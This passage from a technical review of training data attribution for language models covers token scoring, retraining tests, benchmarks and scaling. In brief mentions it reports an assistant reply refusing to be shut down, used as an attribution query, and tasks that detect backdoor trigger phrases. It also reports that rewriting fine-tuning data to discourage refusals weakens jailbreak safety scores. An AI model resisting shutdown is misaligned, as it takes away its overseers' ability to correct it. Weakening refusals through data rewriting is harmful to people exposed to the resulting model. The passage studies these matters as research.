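The clearest improvement is for the gradient product in a setting with distractors and 50 documents per fact. Its recall is 0.01 with the standard score, 0.30 with only the top ten tokens, 0.35 with negative log-odds and 1.00 with both. The next table compares standard scores with scores that use both remedies, averaged over different numbers of documents per fact.

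| Method | Functions | Functions with distractors | Sorting rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient product | 0.07 → 1.00 | 0.00 → 0.99 | 0.04 → 0.31 |
| EK-FAC | 0.59 → 1.00 | 0.06 → 1.00 | 0.19 → 0.55 |
| LoGra | 0.08 → 0.92 | 0.00 → 0.74 | 0.06 → 0.18 |
| TrackStar | 0.14 → 0.96 | 0.03 → 0.13 | 0.07 → 0.32 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

The top-ranked tokens are also more relevant with negative log-odds than with cross-entropy. For the functions without distractors, the answer token is among a document's ten highest-scoring positions 5 to 11 times as often as expected by chance with negative log-odds, compared with 0.2 to 1.3 times with cross-entropy. One document about a sorting rule ranked 1,499th out of 1,500 with cross-entropy, which gave higher scores to the names of the items, but 12th with negative log-odds, which gave higher scores to the names of the queues.

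With distractors, however, much of the benefit of using only ten tokens comes from removing a bias towards short documents. Averaging divides a distractor's total score by its length of about 12 tokens, but divides a real source's total by about 240. Adding all the negative log-odds scores instead of averaging them raised recall from 0.05 to 0.85 for the gradient product and from 0.18 to 0.99 for EK-FAC.

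CATT covers only single-token answers and fine-tuning on one narrow task. The fine-tuning also damaged the models. The original model scored 49.5 percent on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, while the three fine-tuned models that Yu and colleagues tested scored between 19.7 and 33.9 percent. The best number of tokens to keep varies by task, and real training data has no known sources to tune it on. BM25 does well because the queries share distinctive words with their sources, so the benchmark cannot show whether gradient scores find sources that a text search would miss.

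### Removing the top documents and retraining

Yu and colleagues also tested the remedies on FTRACE-TREX, a benchmark of facts from Wikipedia. They fine-tuned mT5-small, a 300-million-parameter model, on about 1.56 million short examples, each with a missing phrase to fill in. They then chose 50 facts that the model had learned during fine-tuning. They used each method to select 11,522 examples to remove, less than 1 percent of the data, and fine-tuned the original model again without them. Models retrained on all the data answered 86 percent of the 50 corresponding questions correctly on average.

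| How the removed examples were chosen | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share of the facts' sources removed |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK, standard | 8 | 13% |
| TRAK, negative log-odds | 40 | 24% |
| EK-FAC, standard | 30 | 17% |
| EK-FAC, negative log-odds | 44 | 27% |
| EK-FAC, negative log-odds and top ten tokens | 46 | 28% |
| Gradient product, standard | 7 | 8% |
| Gradient product, negative log-odds and top ten tokens | 23 | 18% |
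| BM25 | 15 | 76% |
| All annotated sources | 9 | 100% |

This is stronger evidence for negative log-odds than the recall results are, because it measures an effect on retrained models. Keeping only the top ten tokens makes little difference here.

Removing every example annotated as stating one of the facts lowered accuracy by only 9 points, so the model must learn much of what it needs from other examples. Some of these probably teach it what kind of answer a question calls for, such as a city when the question is about a birthplace. Removing the examples chosen by EK-FAC with both remedies also lowered accuracy by 14 points on other facts with the same kinds of relation, but by at most 4 points on unrelated facts.

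Negative log-odds can also make the scores worse, because it gives full weight to every token that the model predicts confidently, including trivial ones. In FTRACE-TREX, special tokens surround every answer and the model predicts them almost perfectly, so Yu and colleagues left them out of the scores.

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* reports a contrary result. It used an 8-billion-parameter model to search 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for the sources of facts. It scored the searches by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first sentence that states the fact. Log-odds gradients with one correction factor for the whole sentence scored 0.001. Multiplying each token's gradient by 1 − p, which restores the cross-entropy gradient, raised the score to 0.122.

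Trivial tokens may explain this difference. A pretrained model confidently predicts many word endings and common phrases, and without the factor these tokens count as much as a name or a date. The remedy may therefore suit fine-tuning on a small set of facts better than pretraining, unless there is a way to leave out such tokens.

### Sums, averages and cosines

The bias towards short documents in CATT is one case of a general problem. Suppose exactly one token in a document is relevant to the query. Let every token's gradient have length 1, let the relevant one match the query's gradient, and let all the others be perpendicular to it and to one another. The document's score then depends on how the method combines the tokens:

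| Method | 12 tokens | 240 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0.083 | 0.004 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.29 | 0.065 |
| Average of the top ten | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Adding and averaging the token gradients give the same cosine, because dividing a vector by the number of tokens does not change its direction. The cosine penalises length less than the average does, but irrelevant tokens still turn the document's gradient away from the query's.

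The sum treats both documents equally only because the irrelevant tokens score exactly zero. In practice, these tokens add noise, and longer documents have more of it. When *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* searched a full pretraining set using summed gradients, the dot product often returned long, irrelevant passages, and its mean reciprocal rank was 0.003. Using cosine similarity instead raised the mean reciprocal rank to 0.252.

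Many small overlaps can add up to a high score. Even TrackStar, which uses cosine similarity, sometimes returned repetitive text. For a query that the model had answered with "English", one of TrackStar's top results repeated a website notice about entries available in English and other languages.

Averages have the opposite bias. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) selected data for fine-tuning by comparing the gradients of training examples with those of a few examples from a target benchmark. It averaged the gradient over the tokens of each response and found that longer responses had smaller gradients. This may be partly because differences between the tokens' gradients cancel out in the average. *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation* (2025) found the same negative correlation between length and gradient size throughout the fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter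 model.

The table shows how this affected the selected data and how well a model performed after training on it. MMLU has multiple-choice questions, TydiQA requires short answers from a passage, and BBH requires step-by-step reasoning.

| Benchmark | Response length: random | Response length: product | Response length: cosine | Performance: random | Performance: product | Performance: cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
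| MMLU | 105 | 11 | 15 | 46.5 | 47.3 | 50.2 |
| TydiQA | 105 | 20 | 44 | 52.7 | 52.3 | 56.2 |
| BBH | 105 | 19 | 101 | 38.9 | 37.4 | 41.5 |

Selecting by gradient product favored very short responses for all three benchmarks and did worse than random selection on two. Selecting by cosine similarity did best on all three, although the responses selected for MMLU were still short.

The format of the answers may explain these short selections. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote the questions of five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true or false, lettered multiple choice, or structured data. After a correction for noise, gradients had a cosine similarity of about 0.4 when they came from different benchmarks with the same type of format, but close to zero when the questions were the same and the type of format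 differed. In the data that Xia and colleagues had selected for MMLU, single-letter answers were 3.7 times as common as in the full pool.

Xia and colleagues argue that their method finds examples that use the right reasoning skills, rather than examples that are only superficially similar. The controlled comparison is strong evidence against this claim, but the method may still be useful because training on the right format can improve benchmark results. The comparison used fine-tuning examples with short answers, so its findings may not apply to pretraining documents.

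### Token scores from two opposite updates

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* obtains token scores without computing a gradient for each training passage. The method takes a text that the model has generated and makes two copies of the finished model. It trains one copy for ten small steps to make the text more likely, and the other for ten steps in the opposite direction to make it less likely. It then runs both copies on the training data and scores each passage by the absolute difference between its average token losses under the two copies.

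The method relies on a symmetry in influence functions. The product g_query · H⁻¹g_z stays the same when the query and the training example z trade places, so the effect of training on the query can stand in for the effect of training on z. For the token version, the score is the absolute difference in the token's log-probability:

token score = |log p(token) under one copy − log p(token) under the other|

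This assigns each difference to the token being predicted, while the chain-rule formula assigns it to a position in the network. But because the token scores are absolute values, they no longer add up to the document's score. If one token's log-probability rises by 2 and another's falls by 2, each token scores 2, but together they add nothing to the document's score. Well-learned tokens also still tend to score lower, because a small change in log-odds changes the log-probability by only 1 − p times as much, where p is the token's probability. The experiments avoided the length bias by using training passages of 256 tokens each, but averaging the loss could bring it back when documents differ in length.

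The researchers tested the method on small GPT-2-style models. For a generated sentence about ancient Rome, the top passage contained the same phrase, "centered on the city of Rome", and those words had the highest token scores. In another test, the researchers used four texts generated by a model trained on novels and other books. For each text, they removed the top 20, 50 or 100 passages from the training data and retrained the model from scratch. The loss on the texts rose more than it did when BM25, TrackStar or a text-embedding model chose the passages. Four texts are a small sample, and the method needs two passes over the training data for every query.

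The retraining test supports the ranking of passages, but the paper does not verify the causal role of the token scores. Doing so would require retraining without the loss on the highlighted tokens while keeping the rest of each passage.

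## Testing scores by retraining and by known sources

Combining token scores differently can change the ranking of documents a lot, so researchers need to test which rankings to trust. Some tests retrain models on parts of the training data and compare the results with what the scores predict. Others check whether documents that contain a particular fact or pattern rank near the top. A third kind compares the rankings of different methods. Only retraining measures cause and effect. Finding known documents shows that the top results are relevant, and two methods can agree even when both are wrong.

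### Predicting the outputs of retrained models

Park and colleagues introduced the LDS to measure how well summed scores predict the outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the data. The subsets are all the same size, such as half of the data. A method's LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, averaged over many queries. A value of 1 means that the scores rank all the retrained models correctly, and 0 means that they do no better than chance. According to Park and colleagues, 100 to 500 retrained models are enough for a good estimate.

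A small example uses the two Warsaw documents and two documents on other subjects that have no effect on the logit of "Warsaw". These four documents form six pairs. The table compares the logit after training on each pair with the sum of the pair's scores in each of three sets.

| Training data | Actual logit | Leave-one-out effects | Shares of the logit | All credit to Warsaw 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
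| Both Warsaw documents | 3.91 | 1.10 | 3.91 | 1 |
| Warsaw 1 and an unrelated document (two pairs) | 3.36 | 0.55 | 1.96 | 1 |
| Warsaw 2 and an unrelated document (two pairs) | 3.36 | 0.55 | 1.96 | 0 |
| Both unrelated documents | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LDS | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 |

Giving all the credit to one of two identical documents lowers the LDS to 0.58. The leave-one-out effects and the shares of the logit both get a perfect LDS, even though the shares are more than three times as large. The LDS depends only on the order of the sums, so it can't show which of these two definitions is better.

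The perfect LDS also doesn't reveal how the duplicates interact. The first Warsaw document raises the logit by 3.36, and the second adds only 0.55. No sum of fixed scores can reproduce this pattern. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) notes that, more generally, different interactions between training examples can have the same individual scores, so a test of those scores alone can't distinguish the interactions.

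Redundancy in real training data causes a further problem. Suppose ten documents state a fact and each subset contains half of the data. The chance that a subset leaves out all ten is about 1 in 1,000, so 500 retrained models would probably not include one trained without the fact. The LDS would then mostly measure how well the scores predict the effect of training on, say, six copies rather than four.

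### When two runs on the same data differ

Two models trained on the same subset with different random seeds give different outputs, and no attribution score can predict that difference. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show how much it lowers the measured correlation:

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

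R is the number of training runs averaged for each subset. The ratio λ is the variance in the output due to random seeds divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. The table gives the highest correlation a perfect method could reach, calculated from the median λ measured in three settings.

| Model and data | λ | Maximum with one run per subset | Maximum with five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
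| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 images | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| BERT, question–sentence pairs | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

The formula is for ordinary correlation, but rank correlations differed from it by at most about 0.02 in their tests. With one run per subset, an LDS of 0.4 would therefore be close to the maximum on CIFAR-10 and mediocre on GPT-2. Comparing LDS values between papers that used different datasets or numbers of runs makes little sense.

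Vary and colleagues correct for the noise by training at least two models per subset, estimating the variance between them and subtracting its effect. This reproduced the usual five-run LDS with between a half and a fifth as many training runs. They also correct a bias that comes from using few subsets. On CIFAR-10, 32 subsets with this correction were as accurate as 96 without it.

Noise is a much bigger problem when only a single example is removed. Suppose that removing a document raises a query's loss by 0.001, while the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01. Reducing the standard error to half the size of the effect then takes about 800 runs with the document and 800 without it. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy", and that a low correlation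 with it need not mean that the scores are bad. Noise is a good explanation for the near-zero correlations in single-example tests, but it does not explain why EK-FAC did so much worse than MAGIC in the GPT-2 test by Quirke and colleagues. MAGIC's LDS in that test was 0.983, so there was almost no noise in the retraining results.

The meaning of a score is also less clear if two runs on the same data give different models. Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat training as drawing one model at random from all the models that the same data and settings could produce. Removing an example changes this distribution, and the example's influence depends on which change one measures, such as the change in the average output, the change in the output's variance, or the overall distance between the two distributions.

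For example, suppose every run gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.5, but without a particular document, half of the runs give it 0.9 and the other half 0.1. The average is still 0.5, so the document has no influence on the mean, even though removing it changes the prediction in every run. Mlodozeniec and colleagues similarly found that removing one data point in a small regression task changed the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary far more between runs. The LDS would largely miss this effect because it tests how well scores predict the average.

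Mlodozeniec and colleagues also give influence functions a better theoretical basis, without the usual assumption of a single minimum. They prove that if training settles in any local minimum, differentiating through the whole training run eventually gives the same answer as an influence function, except in directions where the loss is flat. The proof assumes a suitably shrinking learning rate and some other conditions. On a small regression task, the two methods' predictions had a correlation of about 0.9 late in training. Language model training usually stops long before it settles in a minimum, so the result is more reassuring for small networks.

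Rankings can depend heavily on the training run. *f-INE* (2025) reports that influence functions, TracIn and TRAK all give inconsistent scores when only the order of the training data changes. One example scored high when it came early in training and much lower when it came later. In the arithmetic experiment by Lee and colleagues, the rankings of text blocks hardly correlated between runs. Scores from one run are enough to explain that run's model, but deciding which data to buy or delete requires averaging scores over several runs.

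### Removing a pattern and then looking for it

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues tested whether scores find the sentences that taught a model a grammatical pattern or fact. For each pattern, they trained one GPT-2-style model on all the data and another on only the sentences without the pattern. If the full model prefers "The boy hurt himself" to "The boy hurt herself" and the filtered model does not, the preference probably comes from the removed sentences. They used only such cases as queries, then scored about 5 million training sentences and counted how many of the ten highest-ranked contained the pattern.

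The training sets ranged from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. The study compared gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC. It ranked sentences by their score for the correct version of the query minus their score for the incorrect version. The table gives the best results for the largest training set and for a separate model trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

| Property | Example | Share of the top ten with the property | BM25 in comparison |
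|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | up to 86% | worse |
| Wh-islands | "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | up to 51% | about equal |
| Negative polarity items | "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | up to 51% | worse |
| Reflexives | "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | up to 30% | 100% |
| Facts, mixed public text | Paris is the capital of France | up to 35% | worse |
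| Facts, Wikipedia | Paris is the capital of France | up to 26% | worse |

BM25's perfect result on reflexives is less impressive than it looks, because the two versions of the query differ only in the word "himself" or "herself", and subtracting one BM25 score from the other leaves a search for that word. The subtraction hurts BM25 on facts. If the pair is "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", only "France" and "Germany" affect the ranking, so a sentence about France scores about as well as one that also names Paris. BM25 does much better on facts when it uses only the correct version of the query.

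The gradient scores also depend on particular words. For reflexives and wh-islands, less than 3 percent of the correct results contained a different instance of the pattern from the query. For negative polarity items, such as "anymore" and "ever", about 30 percent did. The correct results were therefore mostly other uses of the same words, and there is only limited evidence that the scores reflect a shared grammatical rule.

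Many results that counted as wrong were still relevant. For "The boy hurt himself", a sentence such as "The boy hurt his knee" could teach the model that "boy" goes with masculine pronouns. K-FAC was the most accurate method for all four grammatical patterns, and TrackStar was the most accurate for facts. Gradient similarity was generally the weakest.

For facts, 66 percent of the sentences in K-FAC's top ten for the Wikipedia model named only one of the fact's two entities, such as Paris or France, and 19 percent named both. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these fragments to the cosine, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

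A sentence that names only Paris could still help the model answer "Paris", by making that answer more likely for any question about a city. The experiment makes this hard to rule out because, for entities with fewer than 30,000 mentions, the filter also removed sentences that named only one of the two entities. Some of the sentences counted as wrong were therefore among those whose removal made the model lose the fact. Even 19 percent is far above chance, because a fact may have only about ten supporting sentences among 5 million.

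The filtering had surprisingly little effect on the models' factual accuracy. On the 601 facts with enough support in the mixed text, the full model scored 18.8 percent and the filtered model 15.1 percent. On Wikipedia, accuracy on 3,221 facts fell 3.2 points from 20.5 percent. A fact counted as correct only if the model ranked the right answer first for three different phrasings, among about 32 candidates on average, so the remaining accuracy can't be luck. The filtered models may have learned the facts from indirect evidence, or from sentences the filter missed because they used unusual names.

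These small drops combine losses and gains. The filtered Wikipedia model lost 261 facts, which alone would have lowered accuracy by about 8 points, so it must have gained roughly 160 others. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that removing "Warsaw", for example, lets "Prague" become the top answer for the Czech Republic. But the two models were also trained on their data in different orders, and the study used one seed, so chance could account for some of the gains and losses. Some of the queries may therefore concern facts whose loss had little to do with the removed sentences.

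### Benchmarks with planted sources

Fine-tuning allows cleaner tests because researchers can plant the sources themselves. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) took statements about 20 entities and replaced the entity in half of the statements with a wrong one, for example changing Microsoft to Google. The queries were held-out questions that the fine-tuned model always answered with the planted wrong entity. The replacements were meant to reduce the word overlap that makes text search effective on other benchmarks, including the CATT tasks. The table gives the share of the planted sources that each method ranked in its top 50.

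| Method | Pythia 1B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.305 | 0.236 | 0.313 |
| Hidden-state similarity | 0.376 | 0.552 | 0.625 |
| Gradient product | 0.466 | 0.465 | 0.226 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.493 | 0.584 | 0.626 |
| LESS | 0.500 | 0.573 | 0.491 |
| EK-FAC | 0.465 | 0.485 | not tested |

All the gradient methods beat BM25 on the two small models, and the cosine did so on all three. On the largest model, however, comparing hidden states works as well as the best gradient method, so Jiao and colleagues' conclusion that attribution methods consistently outperform the baselines is too strong for that model. The results for Pythia also rest on few queries, probably no more than about 25, because the model gave the planted answer to only 9 percent of the held-out questions.

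Another task was to find the unsafe examples, fewer than 100 in total, mixed into 10,000 ordinary conversations. In a harder version, the training data also contained about 100 refusals of unsafe requests. The next table shows the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if every unsafe example ranks above all the others. The gradient and hidden-state scores come from Llama 3.1 8B. WildGuard is a separate model that classifies text as safe or unsafe.

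| Method | Without refusals | With refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state similarity | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| Gradient product | 0.371 | 0.234 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 |

Every method except the classifier wrongly ranked refusals high. This error is easier to explain for methods that use hidden states, since a refused request and an answered one can have very similar hidden states. But a gradient score should rank refusals near the bottom, because training on a refusal makes a harmful answer to a similar request less likely. The high ranks suggest that the style or subject of the request often outweighed the effect of the response.

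Jiao and colleagues also removed the 30 highest-ranked examples and fine-tuned the models again. They report that LESS improved safety more than the other methods, but the results are noisy. Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned with all the unsafe data gave fully harmful answers to 60 percent of the requests in one benchmark. Hidden-state similarity had identified the unsafe data for that benchmark almost perfectly, but the rate rose to 74 percent after the 30 examples it ranked highest were removed. These rates are averages over five rounds of generated answers, which does not remove the randomness of training.

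Simple methods chose useful training data about as well as gradients did. After a short stretch of pretraining on selected text, a model with 1 billion parameters averaged 50.26 percent on seven tasks, whether the text was selected by gradient cosines or by BM25. Random selection gave 49.83 percent, and a classifier of educational quality gave 50.63 percent. In fine-tuning for single benchmarks, LESS did no better than random selection on MMLU and worse on BBH, although Xia and colleagues had found clear gains on both with a different model and data pool.

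Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, reached a more negative conclusion. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models with LoRA, a technique that trains small added matrices. For each query, they checked whether the highest-ranked training example belonged to the right group, such as harmful requests, texts with the same emotion, or prompts with the same hidden trigger phrase. The table gives the Llama 2 results as ranges across two influence-function methods and a plain gradient product.

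| Task | Influence and gradient scores | Hidden-state similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 20 harmful examples among 40 | 92.5–95.0% | 97.5% |
| 20 harmful examples among 80 | 29.2–52.5% | 97.5% |
| 20 harmful examples among 250 | 0.1–7.3% | 97.7% |
| Five emotions | 26.7–33.2% | 88.5% |
| Ten ways to transform a sentence | 14.0–39.0% | 100% |
| Ten kinds of arithmetic problem | 98.0–99.0% | 100% |
| One trigger phrase | 72.0–73.0% | 100% |
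| Five trigger phrases | 26.0–42.6% | 100% |

With 20 harmful examples among 250, a random guess would be right 8 percent of the time, so the scores did worse than chance. This suggests a bias more than a lack of information. A few harmless examples with very large gradients could rank first for almost every query, because none of the three methods divides by the length of the gradient, a step that helped in most of the DATE-LM tests.

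Li, Zhao and colleagues give three reasons for the failures. Damping can make the curvature correction almost disappear, fine-tuning may not converge, and changes in parameters need not reflect changes in behaviour. To support the third, they show that fine-tuning on harmless data and on harmful data moved the parameters by the same distance, 0.13, although only the harmful data made the model unsafe.

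This argument leaves out the direction of the parameter change. An influence function multiplies the change in the parameters by the query's gradient, so two changes of the same length can have very different effects. The two fine-tuned models were 0.18 apart, the distance expected if they had moved in perpendicular directions. The first two reasons are more convincing.

These tasks reward recognising similar texts, which hidden-state similarity does very well, so the results also don't show that it is the better measure of influence. When Park and colleagues used the LDS to compare methods on image classifiers and BERT, scores based on similar representations did not meaningfully predict the behaviour of retrained models. Li, Zhao and colleagues did find that training on the examples chosen by hidden-state similarity gave better results on the emotion and sentence tasks. This shows that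 the chosen examples are useful by themselves, but a model trained on everything might do just as well if they were removed.

The removal experiment on FTRACE-TREX shows the difference. BM25 found more of the annotated sources, but deleting the examples EK-FAC selected did more damage.

### Agreement between methods

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares 12 methods with one another. Four use gradients, three use the model's internal states, two use separate text-embedding models, and three count shared words. Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned seven models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on each of five datasets, then compared the methods' scores for 1,000 documents per model and dataset.

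Different kinds of methods agreed little with each other for every model and dataset. For example, the rankings from gradients and from text embeddings were almost uncorrelated. The researchers also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method ranks higher. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75 percent only between methods of the same kind. Between different kinds, it exceeded 65 percent only for word-based methods paired with text embeddings.

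For a single query, the more pairs of documents two methods put in the same order, the more their full rankings correlate, because a ranking consists of pairwise comparisons. If 75 percent of pairs are in the same order, the rank correlation Kendall's tau is 0.5. Schoenegger and Roth nevertheless suggest that two methods can agree on most pairs even if their full rankings barely correlate, and they report this pattern for plain gradient similarity and a version with a curvature correction.

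The reported pattern probably arises because the pairwise test fits a separate rule for each query, and this rule can reverse a method's ranking. Suppose two methods give identical rankings for half of the queries and opposite rankings for the other half. Their average rank correlation is zero, but the test would find perfect agreement. A curvature correction that sometimes reverses the scores could produce this pattern. The disagreement would be serious for someone using the scores to interpret a prediction, because examples that support the prediction would appear to oppose it.

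Low agreement suggests that a shortlist made by text search, like the one Grosse and colleagues tried, will miss many of the documents with the highest gradient scores, though it does not show which method is right. Schoenegger and Roth recommend making the shortlist with a gradient-based method that needs less compute.

### Deleting, reweighting and rewriting the same examples

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) took one set of high-scoring examples and changed them in different ways. They studied abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. Using EK-FAC and 300 such questions, they scored the fine-tuning data of four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They then selected the 2.5 percent of examples that should strengthen abstention most and the 2.5 percent that should weaken it most.

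For each group, the researchers deleted the examples, doubled their weight, or kept the questions and rewrote the responses. They wrote the new responses either to decline to answer or to encourage answering. They then fine-tuned the original model again with the data in the same order. For comparison, they repeated each change on random examples.

Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had small, inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and did not reliably work better than doing the same to random examples. Trying other weights did not steadily increase the effect. But rewriting the responses consistently moved abstention in the intended direction, and had larger effects than rewriting the responses of random examples.

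A second experiment tested OLMo2-7B's refusals of harmful requests. The table gives safety scores on two sets of harmful prompts. The model trained on the unmodified data scored 0.792 on WildJailbreak and 0.841 on HarmBench. "Supporting" and "opposing" refer to the two ends of the influence ranking.

| Change | WildJailbreak: supporting | WildJailbreak: opposing | WildJailbreak: random | HarmBench: supporting | HarmBench: opposing | HarmBench: random |
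|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite as refusals | 0.880 | 0.831 | 0.795 | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite to discourage refusals | 0.334 | 0.471 | 0.346 | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |
| Double the weight | 0.779 | 0.784 | 0.793 | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Delete | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.763 | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |

Much of the effect comes from the rewriting itself. When the new responses discouraged refusals, rewriting random examples lowered the WildJailbreak score almost as much as rewriting the supporting examples did. On HarmBench, however, rewriting the supporting examples lowered the score about twice as much as rewriting random ones. Rewriting the supporting examples as refusals also made the model too cautious. Its score on XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, fell from 0.516 to 0.252.

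Luo and colleagues take the results as evidence that influence scores identify examples with "behavioral leverage", even if changing their weight does little. The comparison with random examples supports this for abstention. But rewriting examples adds new information to the training data, so its success is not evidence that the original examples caused the behaviour. The scores may simply identify questions on the right subject, so that new responses to them generalise well to the test questions. Consistent with this, examples from both ends of the ranking had high values along a direction in the model's hidden states that represents unanswerable questions.

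### Why a score can fail a test

The failed deletions do not show that the influence scores were wrong. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) stresses the difference between the quantity a score is supposed to estimate and the approximation used to estimate it. The deletions may have failed because the scores targeted the wrong quantity, because the approximation was poor, or because the training data was redundant.

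One possible reason for the weak effects of deletion is that EK-FAC's approximations make the scores inaccurate. If so, calculating the same quantity more exactly should bring the scores closer to the results of retraining. Hong and colleagues found that more accurate curvature estimates did this in small networks.

Even a perfect estimate will fail if it estimates the wrong quantity. In the networks studied by Bae and colleagues, influence scores matched the PBRF almost perfectly but had little relationship to the results of retraining. The abstention study has an additional mismatch, because its scores estimate a change in the average log-probability of certain responses, while its results measure how often the model declines to answer. Deleting the examples could lower that log-probability exactly as predicted without changing which questions the model declines. Comparing the predicted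 and actual changes in log-probability would show whether this had happened.

When training data is redundant, deleting examples can have almost no effect even if their scores are right. A fine-tuning set may contain thousands of examples that teach a model to admit what it doesn't know, and deleting 2.5 percent of the data leaves most of them in place. In the arithmetic experiment by Lee and colleagues, deleting all the worked solutions did far more damage than their average score suggested, which is a reason to distrust small effects when data is redundant.

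Deleting larger and larger groups of examples in order of score can help distinguish redundancy from a bad ranking. If the data is redundant, the effect should be small at first and then grow quickly when few similar examples are left, as it does when the second Warsaw document is deleted. If the ranking is no better than chance, the effect should grow as fast as it does with random deletions.

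## Comparing scores across model sizes

Raw scores from models of different sizes are not directly comparable. This matters because researchers often save computation by scoring training data with a smaller proxy model and assuming that the results carry over to the large one. Suppose one model stores the logit of "Warsaw" as a single weight, another stores it as the sum of two weights, and both give the same probabilities. In the second model, each training example's gradient has two equal entries instead of one, so every gradient product doubles. Dividing by the curvature cancels the doubling, because the curvature in that direction doubles too, but damping makes the cancellation incomplete. A larger model is also usually more confident about the query, which makes the query's gradient smaller.

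Grosse and colleagues give their scores a unit. A score of 1 means that adding another copy of a training sequence would raise the log-probability of the query's answer by 1. One of their queries is a joke answer about Justin Bieber as prime minister of Canada. In a model with 810 million parameters, a passage about the band Nickelback scores 2.57 for this answer. In a model with 52 billion parameters, a satirical article that ranks near the top scores 0.096. Taken literally, the score of 2.57 means that one more copy of the passage would make the smaller model 13 times as likely to write the whole answer, which is hard to believe. The damping also differs between the models, because it depends on the average curvature of each layer.

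Some comparisons don't need a common unit. Researchers can compare the share of the training data that passes a fixed threshold, the content of the top-ranked examples, or the order in which two models rank the same examples. They can also remove the top-ranked examples, retrain each model and compare the effects.

### The share of support samples

Li and colleagues counted support samples in four GPT-2 models of different sizes, all trained on WikiText-2.

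| Parameters | Evaluation loss | Support samples | Share of training samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 5.05 | 1.29 million | 54% |
| 345 million | 5.01 | 1.28 million | 54% |
| 774 million | 5.02 | 1.13 million | 47% |
| 1.5 billion | 5.13 | 1.26 million | 53% |

They conclude that their findings are consistent across scales. But the evaluation loss also barely changes with model size, and it is highest for the largest model. WikiText-2 is far too small for these models. The largest has more than 600 parameters per training sample, while the models in *Small-to-Large Generalization* had about 20 training tokens per parameter. At that ratio, even the smallest GPT-2 model would need about 2.3 billion tokens, roughly 1,000 times as many as WikiText-2 contains.

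The steady share is therefore weak evidence about large models trained on enough data. Support samples are those a model still predicts badly, so their share should fall as the model gets better at predicting its training text. The share at 774 million parameters may be lower just because of the choice of checkpoint, since the models may have fit their training data to different degrees when their validation loss was lowest.

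Other results for the model with 774 million parameters are close to those for the smallest one. Support samples make up 82 percent of verbs and 16 percent of punctuation marks, compared with 86 and 20 percent for the smallest model. Training the full model on only the support samples raises the test loss from 5.02 to 6.67, while removing the same number of samples at random raises it to 5.51. These repetitions make it less likely that the original results were a fluke of one model, but all the models had the same shortage of data.

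Models with equal shares of support samples could also have different samples in those shares. Two groups that each contain 54 percent of the data could have as little as 8 percent of the data in common. The large overall agreement on verbs and punctuation makes such a small overlap unlikely, but measuring the overlap directly would better test whether difficulty carries over between sizes.

### From shared words to shared themes

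Grosse and colleagues compared the content of top-ranked training sequences across four pretrained models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. They scored 512-token sequences with EK-FAC influence functions, using only the MLP layers. Some queries were simple facts, and many others were answers from a conversational assistant, including replies in which it played a dangerous AI.

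They took some candidates from their text-search shortlists of 10,000 sequences per query. They also scanned at least 10 million unfiltered sequences, or about 5 billion tokens, only a fraction of the training data. They had estimated that for most queries, scanning 5 million sequences would find as many high-scoring ones as the text search did.

The table gives examples of high-scoring sequences for the smallest and largest models.

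| Query | 810 million parameters | 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant refuses to be shut down | Political news containing "continue existing" | A science-fiction scene with the computer Hal |
| An assistant rejects a trade between helpfulness and harmlessness | A comment on misinformation containing "a race to the bottom" | An article on designing safe goals for AI |
| A joke answer about Justin Bieber | News of a Grammy nomination for Nickelback | Satire about Brexit on a Scottish island |
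| A word problem about selling clips | A lawsuit about the clips on an elevator | A worked calculation about numbers of friends |
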